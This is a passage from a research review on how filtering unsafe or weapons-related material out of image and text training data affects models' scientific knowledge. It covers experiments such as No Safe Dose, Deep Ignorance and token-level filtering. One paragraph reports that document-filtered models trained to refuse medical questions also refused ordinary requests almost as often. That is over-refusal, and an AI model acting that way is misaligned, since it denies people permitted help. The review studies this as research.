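Creţu and colleagues then trained a generator on each collection before and after filtering, with the same starting weights and settings. They measured overall quality with a score that compares generated pictures with real ones. Across four sets of captions, filtering made a statistically significant difference in only two cases.

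The results were less reassuring when they tested single subjects that often appear with children. They gave each model the prompts "playground", "mother" and "woman" 50 times each, and people judged the pictures:

- After filtering, the LAION-Face model produced recognisable playgrounds less often. The CC3M model did not get worse.
- Both filtered models drew mothers who looked older.
- The filtered LAION-Face model also drew more women and mothers in the style of paintings and other artwork instead of photographs.
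- Neither model had more trouble drawing a woman, and drawing a mother even became easier in some cases, perhaps because the remaining pictures had fewer people in them.

The contents of the two collections may explain the difference. Every LAION-Face image contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures are mostly children's, so the filter probably removed most of the playground pictures. About 58% of CC3M images have no people, so many pictures of empty playgrounds could remain. Whether a model loses a related subject may therefore depend on whether its training data also shows that subject without the thing the filter targets.

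Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, reports that the unfiltered models often drew mothers holding babies. The filter removed pictures of babies and, with them, many pictures of younger mothers. Models trained on the filtered data could still draw a "mother", but she looked more like the mothers in the remaining pictures. Similarly, a filter that removed pictures of chemists at work but kept those of chemists receiving prizes could leave a model that can draw chemists but never shows them using equipment.

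Creţu and colleagues also tried detectors with far fewer false positives, to see whether detection errors had caused the changes. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked significantly more like artwork. On CC3M, however, the model had new problems. It produced fewer playgrounds, and its images of mothers looked more like artwork. The more accurate detectors fixed only some of the side effects, as we would expect if the choice of category causes part of the damage.

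### Seven training sets with different amounts of unsafe material

*No Safe Dose* at first appears to contradict these findings. Its researchers trained the same generator on seven sets of pictures. The original set had 7.94 million images, of which LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 (1.2%) as unsafe. The researchers made the other sets by removing the flagged images, adding copies of them or taking smaller samples.

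The researchers then gave each model 10,000 prompts, nine in ten designed to elicit unsafe pictures. To measure quality, they generated 30,000 pictures from COCO captions and calculated the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the generated pictures as a group are more like real ones.

| Training images | Unsafe share | Output judged unsafe | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
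| 7.85 million | 0% | 16.6% | 28.1 | 0.261 |
| 7.94 million (original) | 1.2% | 20.6% | 27.9 | 0.260 |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 25.5% | 28.0 | 0.261 |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 27.7 | 0.260 |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% | 26.3 | 0.260 |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 26.8 | 0.261 |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 26.5 | 0.256 |

Removing the flagged images lowered unsafe output by 4.1 percentage points before rounding and barely changed the quality scores. With harmless prompts, only about 1% of pictures were unsafe regardless of the training data, so filtering helped only when someone was trying to get unsafe pictures.

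In a further experiment, the researchers removed only half of the unsafe images. Unsafe output fell by about 1.6 points, compared with 4.4 points in the same test when they removed them all. The sampling error is too large to be sure of the exact proportions, but the result gives developers some reason to want high recall. If the last few unsafe images matter as much as the first, a filter that misses many loses much of the benefit.

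But the benefit varied by category. LlavaGuard's policy puts weapons and drugs in one category, which the researchers label "weapons". This category made up 37.5% of the flagged training images but accounted for only 0.8 points of the 4.1-point reduction in unsafe output. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. Per image removed, filtering nudity reduced unsafe output about three times as much as filtering weapons. Adding copies of unsafe images to the training set also didn't raise the weapons figure any further.

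This may be because the model could still learn what a gun looks like from pictures that LlavaGuard classified as safe, such as those of weapons in legal settings. If so, a developer could achieve more through filtering only by removing those pictures too, including photos of museum pieces and engineering drawings.

The 0.8-point figure is uncertain. When the researchers retrained the model on the fully filtered set with different random starting points, average unsafe output ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%, so a small change in one category could be partly due to chance. The test also judges pictures by how they look, so a picture of someone pointing a gun counts as unsafe, but a diagram that would help a person make a nerve agent might not.

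### The four-classifier filter

The researchers also tried a stricter rule, under which all four of their safety classifiers had to rate an image safe. This rule discarded a further 14.7% of the images that had already passed LlavaGuard, or about 1.15 million. Unsafe output fell from 16.6% to 13.6%.

Nearly all the additional removals came from LlamaGuard-3, which flagged 12.8% of the original images, while the other three classifiers each flagged between 1.2% and 2.4%. About 93% of the discarded pictures were flagged by only one classifier. This suggests that many were harmless, but doesn't prove it, since one classifier can be right when the others are wrong. A single classifier can therefore account for most of the images a combined filter removes, and developers can identify it by counting how many images each classifier flags.

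Some of the 3-point improvement may also have had other causes. When the researchers repeated the comparison with two smaller sets of 769,000 images each, the strict rule lowered unsafe output by only 1.5 points.

The 14.7% figure applies to AI-generated pictures, which made up the whole training set. On 1.5 million real web images from MONET, the four-classifier rule would have discarded about 6%, mainly because LlamaGuard-3 flagged only 3.4% of them. The classifiers agreed more often about real images than about AI-generated ones. These rates don't show which subjects lost the most images.

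The published scores show that filtering did not reduce image quality, but they cover only the seven main sets, where filtering removed at most 1.2% of the original images. The strict rule discards 14.7%, so it could affect quality more, and the loss may be concentrated in a few subjects.

Restoring lost subjects later could also weaken the filter's protection. The researchers gave the fully filtered model extra training on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers considered safe, and its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest that the model became better at drawing realistic pictures of any kind. Developers who use extra training to fill gaps, as OpenAI and Stability AI did, may therefore need to run new safety tests, even if every added picture is harmless.

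### Why everyday captions can hide damage to science

The quality scores in *No Safe Dose* summarise pictures of everyday scenes, and the formula for the FID shows how little a rare subject can affect them. A program turns each picture into a vector of visual features and compares the real pictures (r) with the generated ones (g):

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ is the average vector of a group, Σ describes how its vectors vary, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The calculation uses only these group statistics, so it does not measure whether an individual picture is correct.

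Suppose 30 of the 30,000 captions mentioned laboratory equipment, and filtering made those 30 pictures so much worse that their vectors moved an average distance d in the same direction. The overall average would move by d/1,000. If the averages had matched perfectly before, the first term of the formula would rise by only d²/1,000,000. The second term would also change very little, because it pools all 30,000 pictures. If no caption mentioned laboratory equipment, the model could lose all ability to draw it without any effect on the score.

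A third measure, ImageReward, predicts how much people would like a picture. Like the CLIP score, it is an average over the same captions. Neither measure was designed to check whether a structural formula has the right number of bonds or whether a drawing of the heart connects the vessels correctly.

The table above also gives direct evidence that these scores miss large losses. The smallest training set has about 1.3% of the original images, yet the model trained on it had a slightly better FID than the model trained on the original set. The first model saw each picture about 250 times and the second about three times. The other 98.7% of the images presumably taught the second model something. A measure based on the features of another vision model did show a loss. On the safety-test prompts, the distance between the generated pictures and the comparison images rose from 36.4 to 71.1, which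 the researchers interpret as reduced variety.

Scores that stay level when 98.7% of the training images are removed at random can't rule out harm from removing a few thousand tissue slides. Filtering might not harm the science pictures a generator makes, but showing that would require a test with science prompts.

The choice of training data may also have concealed damage from filtering. The artificial pictures came from existing image generators, whose developers had already chosen their own training data. If those generators produced few accurate laboratory scenes, the filter had few scientific images to remove.

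### What the discarded pictures could have taught

Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Pristine Models* that removing pictures can also worsen a model's images of subjects the filter leaves alone. They argue that a picture is rarely entirely unsafe. A photograph of a rifle on sand also shows how light falls on dark metal, how shadows lie on sand and how a camera angle changes an object's shape. A model can use what it learns from these details when it draws something harmless.

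The researchers treated ImageNet's 131 dog-like classes as safe and the other 869, which include garbage trucks and ladybirds, as unsafe. For each of two types of generator, they trained one model on all the classes and another on only the dog-like ones, then used every model to generate pictures of the dog-like animals. In the table, "realism" is the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of real ones, and "variety" is the share of real pictures that fall within the range of generated ones.

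| Generator and training data | Correct animal | Realism | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion type, all classes | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion type, safe classes only | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| MMJiT type, all classes | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| MMJiT type, safe classes only | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

Five of the six scores were lower for models trained only on the safe classes, even though their training data included every picture of the animals they had to generate. Variety fell the most. The sixth score, realism in the second type of generator, improved.

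This test is extreme, since no developer is likely to discard 87% of its image classes, and it can't show how much a model would lose if a filter removed 1% or 5% of its data. But it does show that a laboratory filter could affect more than pictures of laboratories. Photographs of glassware are good examples of transparency, reflection and the curved surface of a liquid, though a model could also learn these from the wine glasses and aquariums in a large corpus.

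Sundara Rajan and colleagues propose keeping the unsafe pictures and confining what is dangerous about them to a removable part of the model. A language model splits each caption in two. For example, "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "an assault rifle", which goes to the removable part, and "a dark object resting on sand", which goes to a part that all pictures share. After training, the developer deletes the removable part.

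In a small demonstration with handwritten digits, the researchers treated 0 to 4 as safe and 5 to 9 as unsafe, and trained the model on images in which only the unsafe digits had thick strokes. After they deleted the removable part of the model, it could draw a thick 4, which it had never seen, and did not draw the unsafe digits. On ImageNet, their method matched or beat training on safe classes alone in all six comparisons, and a classifier recognised the forbidden classes in almost none of its pictures.

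The method wouldn't preserve scientific content if the unsafe category were too broad. If a developer labelled all laboratory equipment unsafe, the model would still learn how glass shines but not what a flask looks like. The method would help only if the developer had already defined the category narrowly and wanted to keep the rest of each picture.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the conflict arises because the researchers measured different things. *No Safe Dose* found no loss of quality. Creţu and colleagues also found little change in their overall score, even after removing more than a quarter of their images, but they found damage when they prompted for particular subjects. OpenAI likewise discovered the problem with "a ceo" by looking at one kind of prompt. *No Safe Dose* did not test for such changes, so its results are compatible with the other two findings.

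The datasets also differed in how much was removed and how it was chosen. LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of one pool, OpenAI's filters removed about 5% of another, and the children filter removed about 27% of two more. A random sample keeps every subject at roughly its original share, which may be why the model trained on 100,000 images still drew everyday scenes well. A filter aimed at one subject, such as children or laboratories, lowers that subject's share. A laboratory filter would probably harm a model's pictures of science more than the children filter harmed pictures of playgrounds, because it would target laboratories directly, while the children filter removed playgrounds only when children appeared in them.

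Creţu and colleagues expect that larger datasets would make it easier for a filtered model to draw related subjects, since more pictures of them would remain after filtering. They do not expect a larger dataset to correct how the model represents a subject. If a filter removes 80% of the photographs of working chemists and 5% of their portraits, the remaining pictures are just as unbalanced in a dataset of a billion images as in one of a million.

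## What removing weapons-related text did to ordinary biology knowledge

The training experiments closest in purpose to a weapons filter used text. Researchers trained language models with and without material on a sensitive subject, then tested them on that subject and on related harmless science.

*Deep Ignorance* describes the filter in the most detail. Its researchers, from the AI laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, focused on models that anyone can download. Users can easily undo safeguards that developers add after training, but teaching a model something it never learned is harder. Their filter targeted knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons, such as how viruses mutate and how scientists modify them.

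### A term list and a classifier

The filter works in two steps:

1. A program searches each document for 6,178 scientific terms and keeps the document if it contains fewer than two. About 91% of documents pass at this point.
2. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents. It removes those that score above a threshold.

The researchers built the list by using a larger language model to extract terms from 15,231 papers on the targeted topics. They kept a term if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled collection were in those papers, so up to 60% of its uses could be in ordinary biology. A published sample of the list includes "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells", "bioinformatics" and "taq dna polymerase", an enzyme that biology students use to copy DNA.

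In a test on labelled documents, the term list found 98% of the targeted ones, with a precision of 58%. These figures and the published accuracy imply that it also flagged about 53% of the harmless documents. Most of those were general biology papers, or versions of them that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures or exams. In a second test, precision fell to 44%, but some drop was inevitable because the extra harmless documents came from web pages the list had already flagged.

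The researchers trained each model in two stages, using 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens with a higher proportion of scientific papers and instructions. These are the shares of documents they removed at three settings:

| Filter | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Term list only | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Term list in the first stage, term list and classifier in the second | 8.42% | 4.96% |
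| Term list and classifier in both stages, lenient threshold | 0.94% | 2.02% |

The classifier spared nearly half of the second-stage documents that the term list would have removed. With the lenient threshold, the two steps removed about a ninth as many first-stage documents as the term list alone. The researchers released the model they trained on this leniently filtered data but left it out of their comparison of test scores, so the comparison doesn't show how much protection they would have given up by keeping the extra documents.

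Even with the classifier, the filter mistakenly removed some harmless documents. The researchers' random samples of removed documents include a report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. They also include useful science, such as an article on combining antibiotics and a question about a method for sequencing RNA from single cells. The researchers conclude that their filters probably have high false positive rates, though they did not measure those rates on the actual training data.

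### What the filtered models still knew

The researchers tested the targeted knowledge in two ways. The multiple-choice test showed the model a question with four possible answers. The other test did not show the answers together, and the researchers checked which one the model gave the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either test and on MMLU.

| Filter in first stage | Filter in second stage | Targeted knowledge, multiple choice | Targeted knowledge, answers not shown together | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
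|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Term list | Term list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Term list | Both steps | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both steps | Both steps | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Both steps | Term list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

With all four filters, the models scored close to chance when the answer options were not shown together, but well above chance on multiple choice. They may have kept some of the knowledge or found clues in the wording of the options, although the researchers had already removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

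General ability barely changed. MMLU scores fell by between 0.1 and 1.8 percentage points, and the average score across the general tests rose in three of the four cases. However, nearly all of the largest rise came from a 7-point gain on a test that involves predicting the last word of a passage, which is a poor measure of scientific knowledge.

The researchers also replaced the text they removed. When they used the classifier in the second stage, they added documents that the term list had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the proportion of scientific text about the same. The other filtered models were trained on some of their remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. The results therefore reflect both filtering and replacement, and a developer who removes scientific material without replacing it might see a larger loss of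 biology knowledge.

### Why the biology tests could miss a narrow loss

The researchers measured ordinary biology knowledge with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with the targeted knowledge. They also left them out of a separate score for non-biology subjects, so neither score covers two of the subjects most likely to lose harmless text to the filter. MMLU's other medical subjects, such as anatomy, are included in the non-biology score, which averages 53 subjects.

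*Deep Ignorance* shows the ordinary biology results in a chart and describes the effects on general abilities as minor. It makes the stronger claim, that filtering caused no apparent net loss, only about knowledge outside biology.

The high-school and college sets together have 454 questions. If a model answers about half correctly, the margin of error is roughly 4.6 percentage points either way. If ten of the questions were about vaccines, and filtering reduced the model from getting half of them right to guessing, it would lose two or three correct answers, and the overall score would fall by about 0.6 points. The test could detect a large loss across school biology but would almost certainly miss the loss of a single topic.

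A more sensitive test would have several hundred questions on each neighbouring subject, such as vaccines, antibiotics or laboratory methods. It would also need a more capable model, because the unfiltered model answered fewer than half of the MMLU questions correctly and so had little advanced knowledge that filtering could remove.

### Anthropic's weapons filter

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that targeted text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers used a small language model to score every training document for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. As in *Deep Ignorance*, they kept the amount of training data equal, here by starting from a larger pool.

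At the chosen threshold, accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

Chen and colleagues also tested knowledge of harmless chemistry and biology separately, because an overly strict filter was likely to damage it first. When they made the filter too strict, the losses were mainly in those two subjects. At the threshold they chose, they found no significant loss there or in general knowledge, mathematics, prose or code.

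This is good but limited evidence that a developer can reduce weapons knowledge without a large loss of basic science. The unfiltered model was less than 9 points better than guessing on the weapons questions. If it knew equally little advanced chemistry, the test could not have revealed a loss there. Chen and colleagues do not say what share of the documents they removed, so their result can't be compared with the 8.42% in *Deep Ignorance*.

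They also found that a classifier can do well in a test and still make a poor filter. Their most accurate classifier, a large language model that followed written instructions, had an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for the small classifier. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it as a second check after the small classifier. A model trained on the resulting filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

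Chen and colleagues suspect that the test documents caused the problem. A language model had written them as answers to harmless or harmful exam questions, so they were much less varied than real web pages. A developer who tested an image filter on tidy textbook photographs could make the same mistake.

### Filtering single tokens

A document filter must keep or discard a whole document, even if only one sentence is a problem. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) give the example of an article about growing vegetables in water that briefly mentions *E. coli* and salmonella. They tested a filter that acts only on the problematic words.

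Rathi and Radford's models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not using the words on both sides of it, which allows it to tell a computer virus from a biological one. In one method, the model could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them.

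They compared these methods with document filtering by training models with between 3% and 50% of all tokens filtered out. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering consistently preserved more biology knowledge. They measured knowledge by how well a model predicted the text of research articles, which is a finer measure than a few hundred exam questions.

In the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computing power. A model trained with the blank-marker method matched an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

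The filtered models did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology but had no effect on other sciences or the humanities. The losses were therefore concentrated in the knowledge closest to the filtered material, as in Anthropic's experiment. AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic*, a newsletter about a related project, attributes this to a model needing some exposure to virology to learn biology.

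Stricter filtering removed more medical knowledge but also reduced performance on everything else. Rathi and Radford argue that a sufficiently large model can recover that lost performance, because a strict filter removes nearly all of the targeted text but leaves some of the harmless text to learn from. That should help with common subjects, but a rare technique that appears in only a few dozen documents might have none left after filtering.

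Document filtering also made models harder to control later. Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with the blank-marker method refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without a notable increase in other refusals.

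Filtered models could still recognise medicine as a subject, but they were worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. This result suggests that a coarse laboratory filter could have a similar effect on a model that interprets images. The model might learn to recognise laboratories in general but not to distinguish an illicit one from a school classroom, which would make precise safeguards harder to add later.

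### Leaving viruses out of a DNA model

Some developers of biological AI select their training data by species. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, learned from DNA sequences instead of written language. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria.

As its developers intended, Evo 2 was poor at predicting the sequences of the excluded viruses. Its predictions of how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses were also close to random. It did much better on proteins from bacteria and humans, which were part of its training data.

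This kind of filter makes few detection errors because genome databases already record which species a sequence comes from, but the category it excludes can still be too broad. For example, it excludes smallpox and Ebola, but also adeno-associated viruses, which infect people without causing any known disease and are used in modified form to deliver gene therapies. Photographs of laboratories have no equivalent of a species label, so an image filter would make more detection errors and could also exclude too broad a category.

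### From text to images

None of these experiments filtered pictures, so the comparison that follows is an argument and not a measurement.

An image filter that caught the same share of hazards as the *Deep Ignorance* text filter would probably remove more harmless material, mainly because images often give less context. A photograph of a fermenter may show only a steel tank, while an article about it normally names the microbe, the product and the reason for growing it. Even with whole documents to assess, the *Deep Ignorance* filter removed a report on oil prices.

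Better classifiers could only partly narrow the gap. In text, adding a classifier that used the whole document spared many of the pages that the term list had flagged. But even a better image classifier couldn't determine what is inside a tank from a picture of its exterior.

But developers can also read a picture's caption, and they can often recover the surrounding web page from Common Crawl. A page from a school or a brewery would settle most doubts about the fermenter. Developers could use a text classifier like those in the experiments to check the surrounding pages and keep pictures from the ones it classified as harmless.

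This would not work for every picture. Many images have no useful caption, and a developer using CommonPool would have to retrieve each page separately. Judging every picture by its page also has the same weakness as document filtering, because a filter could remove a gallery of harmless photographs over one alarming paragraph. Creţu and colleagues found that captions can even make filtering worse if a program only searches them for suspicious words.

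A second argument is that wrongly removing one image should usually do less harm than wrongly removing one document. An article can explain why a reaction works and list the steps, while a photograph of the glassware shows only what the equipment looks like.

But the benefit of removing a dangerous picture is usually smaller too. Suppose a picture contains a tenth as much useful science as a document, and a hazardous picture contains a tenth as much dangerous information. If the image and text filters make errors at the same rates, the balance between useful science lost and dangerous information removed is the same for both. If the image filter makes more errors, its balance is worse.

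Removing ordinary laboratory photographs may be an even worse trade-off than removing text. If the text stays in the training data, a model can still learn most of the dangerous procedures from it. The model can also learn from text what a centrifuge does, but it needs pictures to learn to recognise one, so a photograph filter could remove knowledge that text can't replace.

Some images, such as scanned protocols, labelled diagrams of devices and drawings of chemical structures, can contain exact technical information, much as documents do. The case for filtering these is stronger, and they are also easier to filter because software can read the words and identify many of the structures. A developer worried about weapons could start with such images and leave photographs of equipment alone.

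The text experiments also suggest two ways to reduce the damage. One is to replace removed items with similar ones that a more careful classifier has approved. This requires a second check, because a filter that discards every laboratory picture leaves none to use as replacements. The other is to remove only the dangerous part of an item. If a photograph of a laboratory bench includes a whiteboard with a dangerous recipe, a developer could paint over the whiteboard and keep the rest of the image. T-MARS already masks writing in images, but it does not judge whether the writing is dangerous.

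## What the loss of images costs in scientific ability

The accuracy a model loses when a filter removes images of a subject depends on how quickly accuracy grows with concept frequency, the number of training items that show or mention that subject. Removing half of the centrifuge pictures from a corpus, for example, doesn't halve a model's ability to recognise centrifuges. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured the relation between accuracy and concept frequency for thousands of subjects in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*.

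### Concept frequency and accuracy

They took 4,029 subjects from 27 standard tests of image recognition, image search and image generation. Most are objects, such as a species of fish or a model of aircraft, and some are places or activities. They then counted each subject in five collections of image-text pairs, the largest with 400 million:

1. A program indexed the captions by word, so that it could look up every caption containing a subject's name.
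2. An image-tagging model checked the pictures for the same subjects, using a short description of each that GPT-4 had written.
3. The researchers counted a pair only if the subject appeared in both the caption and the picture.

The third step matters because many captions don't describe their pictures. In 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the collection, the picture and the caption had no subject in common.

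The researchers compared these counts with the scores of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. CLIP's accuracy rose by a roughly constant number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in frequency. This table gives the average accuracy of four of the CLIP models, with subjects grouped by the number of matching pairs in the training data:

| Training data | 0 pairs | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | Average gain per tenfold increase |
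|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 5.1% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% | 10.1 points |
| CC12M | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% | 10.5 points |
| YFCC15M | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% | 7.0 points |
| LAION-400M | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% | 5.9 points |

The last column is calculated from the published averages and leaves out the subjects with no counted pairs. Across all ten CLIP models, the gain ranges from 5.9 to 10.5 points.

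Models might score well on common subjects only because the training data contains pictures very similar to the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues examined models trained on 200 million pairs from which they had removed the 50 million most similar to the tests. Scores fell substantially, but they still rose with a subject's frequency in the training data. The same pattern held for models trained on 30 million AI-generated pictures with a different mix of subjects, and for two variants of CLIP's training method.

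The evidence for image generators is weaker. The main measure was an automatic score for how attractive a picture is, and human ratings from an earlier project didn't follow the trend consistently. Udandarao and colleagues therefore asked six people to judge generated portraits of 360 public figures. Accuracy again rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in how often a person's name appeared in the training captions.

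They also built a recognition test from 290 of the rarest subjects, including eggnog and a tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet. The largest model trained on LAION-400M scored 46.6%, compared with 72.7% on ImageNet. The best model overall scored 71.9%, compared with 83.4% on ImageNet.

Recognition of rare subjects also depends on which pictures a filter keeps, not only on how many. Two of the 40 models had the same design and were trained on different selections from DataComp's pool. The one trained on the best selection (1.4 billion pairs) scored 63.0% on the rare subjects. The other scored 47.0%, although its selection was probably nearly three times as large, since its ImageNet score matches those of models trained on the top 30% by CLIP score. The smaller selection favoured pictures resembling those in ImageNet, which may have helped because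 some of the rare subjects, such as eggnog, are ImageNet categories. But the result also shows that a stricter filter can improve recognition of rare subjects if it keeps the right pictures.

### Later studies of rare subjects

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found a much weaker relation between how often each ImageNet category appears in several web collections and CLIP's accuracy in that category. The correlation was weak, and it became weaker as the training set grew. Ordinary image classifiers, which learn from a fixed list of categories, depended more heavily on frequency.

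Wen and colleagues attribute CLIP's lower dependence on category frequency to how it learns. An ordinary classifier chooses among all 1,000 categories for every picture, so a rare category always competes with the common ones. CLIP chooses only among the image-caption pairs in one batch. A batch of 1,024 pairs contains only about 600 of the categories, so many common ones are absent when a rare one appears. Wen and colleagues reproduced much of the effect in an ordinary classifier by giving it a random subset of the categories at each step. They also found that more descriptive captions made CLIP less dependent on frequency.

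The two findings are compatible. Udandarao and colleagues average accuracy over all the subjects in a frequency range, and these averages can follow a smooth line even if individual subjects vary widely around it. Frequency is therefore a reasonable guide to the average loss across many scientific subjects, but not to the loss for any one of them. After heavy filtering, accuracy on a distinctive object with good captions, such as a microscope, may fall less than the average suggests.

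Some evidence suggests that models also do better on scientific subjects that appear more often in their training data. Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research*, asked four vision-language models about pictures of crystal structures. When the models answered correctly, the material tended to have more Google search results. But the models could have learned about well-known materials from text, so this doesn't isolate the effect of pictures.

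Scientific pictures usually contain several objects, which raises the question of whether a model must have seen them together. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP on photographs whose combination of objects did not occur in its training data. When it had to find a picture from a caption, it did almost as well as with familiar combinations. They could predict its success from the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies:

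f_avg = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_n)^(1/n)

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 pictures of microscopes and 100 of the glass slides used for counting blood cells. The geometric mean of the two counts is 1,000. If a filter removes all but one of the slide pictures, the mean falls to 100, even though every microscope picture remains. A scarce object can therefore limit how well a model interprets a whole scene.

Three of the five researchers had also worked on the original frequency study, and they used the same counting method, so this is not a fully independent confirmation. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) also suggests that models do better on familiar combinations. It compared CLIP's accuracy on generated pictures of paired objects with the objects' pointwise mutual information, which is high when two words occur together more often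 than chance would predict. The correlation was 0.99, with an accuracy gap of 18%. A filter that removed laboratory scenes but kept shop photographs of glassware could therefore weaken a model's understanding of experiments, even if the model still recognised a flask.

### The loss for a given pass rate

The frequency relation gives a simple estimate of what a filter costs. Let n be the number of pictures of a subject and b the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase. On average, with a constant a,

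accuracy(n) = a + b log₁₀(n)

If a filter keeps a share k of the pictures, kn remain. The change in accuracy is then

accuracy(kn) − accuracy(n) = b log₁₀(k)

The starting number n cancels out. This table gives the loss for values of b near the two ends of the observed range:

| Share of pictures kept | Loss if b = 6 | Loss if b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 points | 1 point |
| 50% | 1.8 points | 3 points |
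| 10% | 6 points | 10 points |
| 1% | 12 points | 20 points |

A model loses much less ability when a filter removes some of a subject's pictures than when it removes nearly all of them. If a subject has 10,000 pictures and b is 10, removing 5,000 lowers the score by 3 points. Going from 1,000 pictures to 100 lowers it by 10 points, although that removes only 900.

The choice of category therefore matters more than small errors in the detector. A narrow hazard filter that wrongly flags 20% of harmless laboratory pictures would cause a loss of 1 point or less. A coarse filter that targets all laboratory pictures and finds 95% of them would cause a loss of about 8 to 13 points. Improving the coarse filter's detector to find 99% would increase the loss to between 12 and 20 points.

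The formula applies only to the well-captioned pictures that a filter removes, because Udandarao and colleagues counted only pairs whose caption matched the picture. A quality filter is supposed to remove the other pairs. If it discards a centrifuge photograph captioned "IMG_0417", neither the count nor the predicted accuracy changes.

The ImageNet filtering experiment by Helff and colleagues allows a rough check of the formula, which predicts a drop of 2 to 3.5 points for a category that lost 55% of its pictures. The average drop in the ten most heavily filtered categories was 6.7 points. The difference may be chance, but a larger drop would also make sense because Helff and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, and Wen and colleagues found that such classifiers depend more on frequency.

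The formula is also limited because it comes from comparing different subjects. The original study did not test the effect of removing pictures of one subject. Rare subjects may be harder to recognise partly because many are bird species or aircraft models that look alike, which would make frequency seem more important than it is.

The gain per tenfold increase also varies. For the three LAION-400M models, accuracy rose by 3.6 to 5.4 points at each of the first two steps in the table of results, but by about 9 at the last. Removing some of the images of a common subject may therefore lower accuracy by more than the average of 6 points suggests.

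The estimate also assumes that the surviving pictures resemble the removed ones. If a filter keeps catalogue photographs of pipettes but removes pictures of them in use, the loss could be larger than predicted from the count alone.

The formula also can't predict how a model will do when no examples of a subject are left, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The zero column of the table doesn't give a clear answer either. The LAION-400M models did about as well on subjects with no counted pairs as on those with one to ten, while the CC3M models did much worse. Udandarao and colleagues warn that their counts are noisy. They set the image tagger to avoid false matches, so it missed some real ones, and a subject with a count of zero may still have had pictures in the corpus.

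### Current scores on laboratory images

The frequency studies mostly test whether CLIP can name an object, but a scientist usually needs more than that. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can decide what to do next in an experiment. Its 756 questions in organic chemistry and materials science come from real laboratory records. Each question gives background and one or more pieces of evidence, such as a photograph of a flask, an instrument screen or a spectrum. The model must explain the situation or choose an action, and can earn partial credit.

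Eight models scored between 28.8% and 45.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, followed by GPT-5.5 (43.6%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (41.9%). The list leaves out some newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.1, so the best available score may be higher. Li and colleagues also gave 100 of the chemistry questions to five undergraduates and five PhD-level participants, and then repeated the test on the models with pictures from other questions:

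| Who answered | Correct pictures | Wrong pictures |
|---|---|---|
| PhD-level participants | 45.9% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 19.5% |
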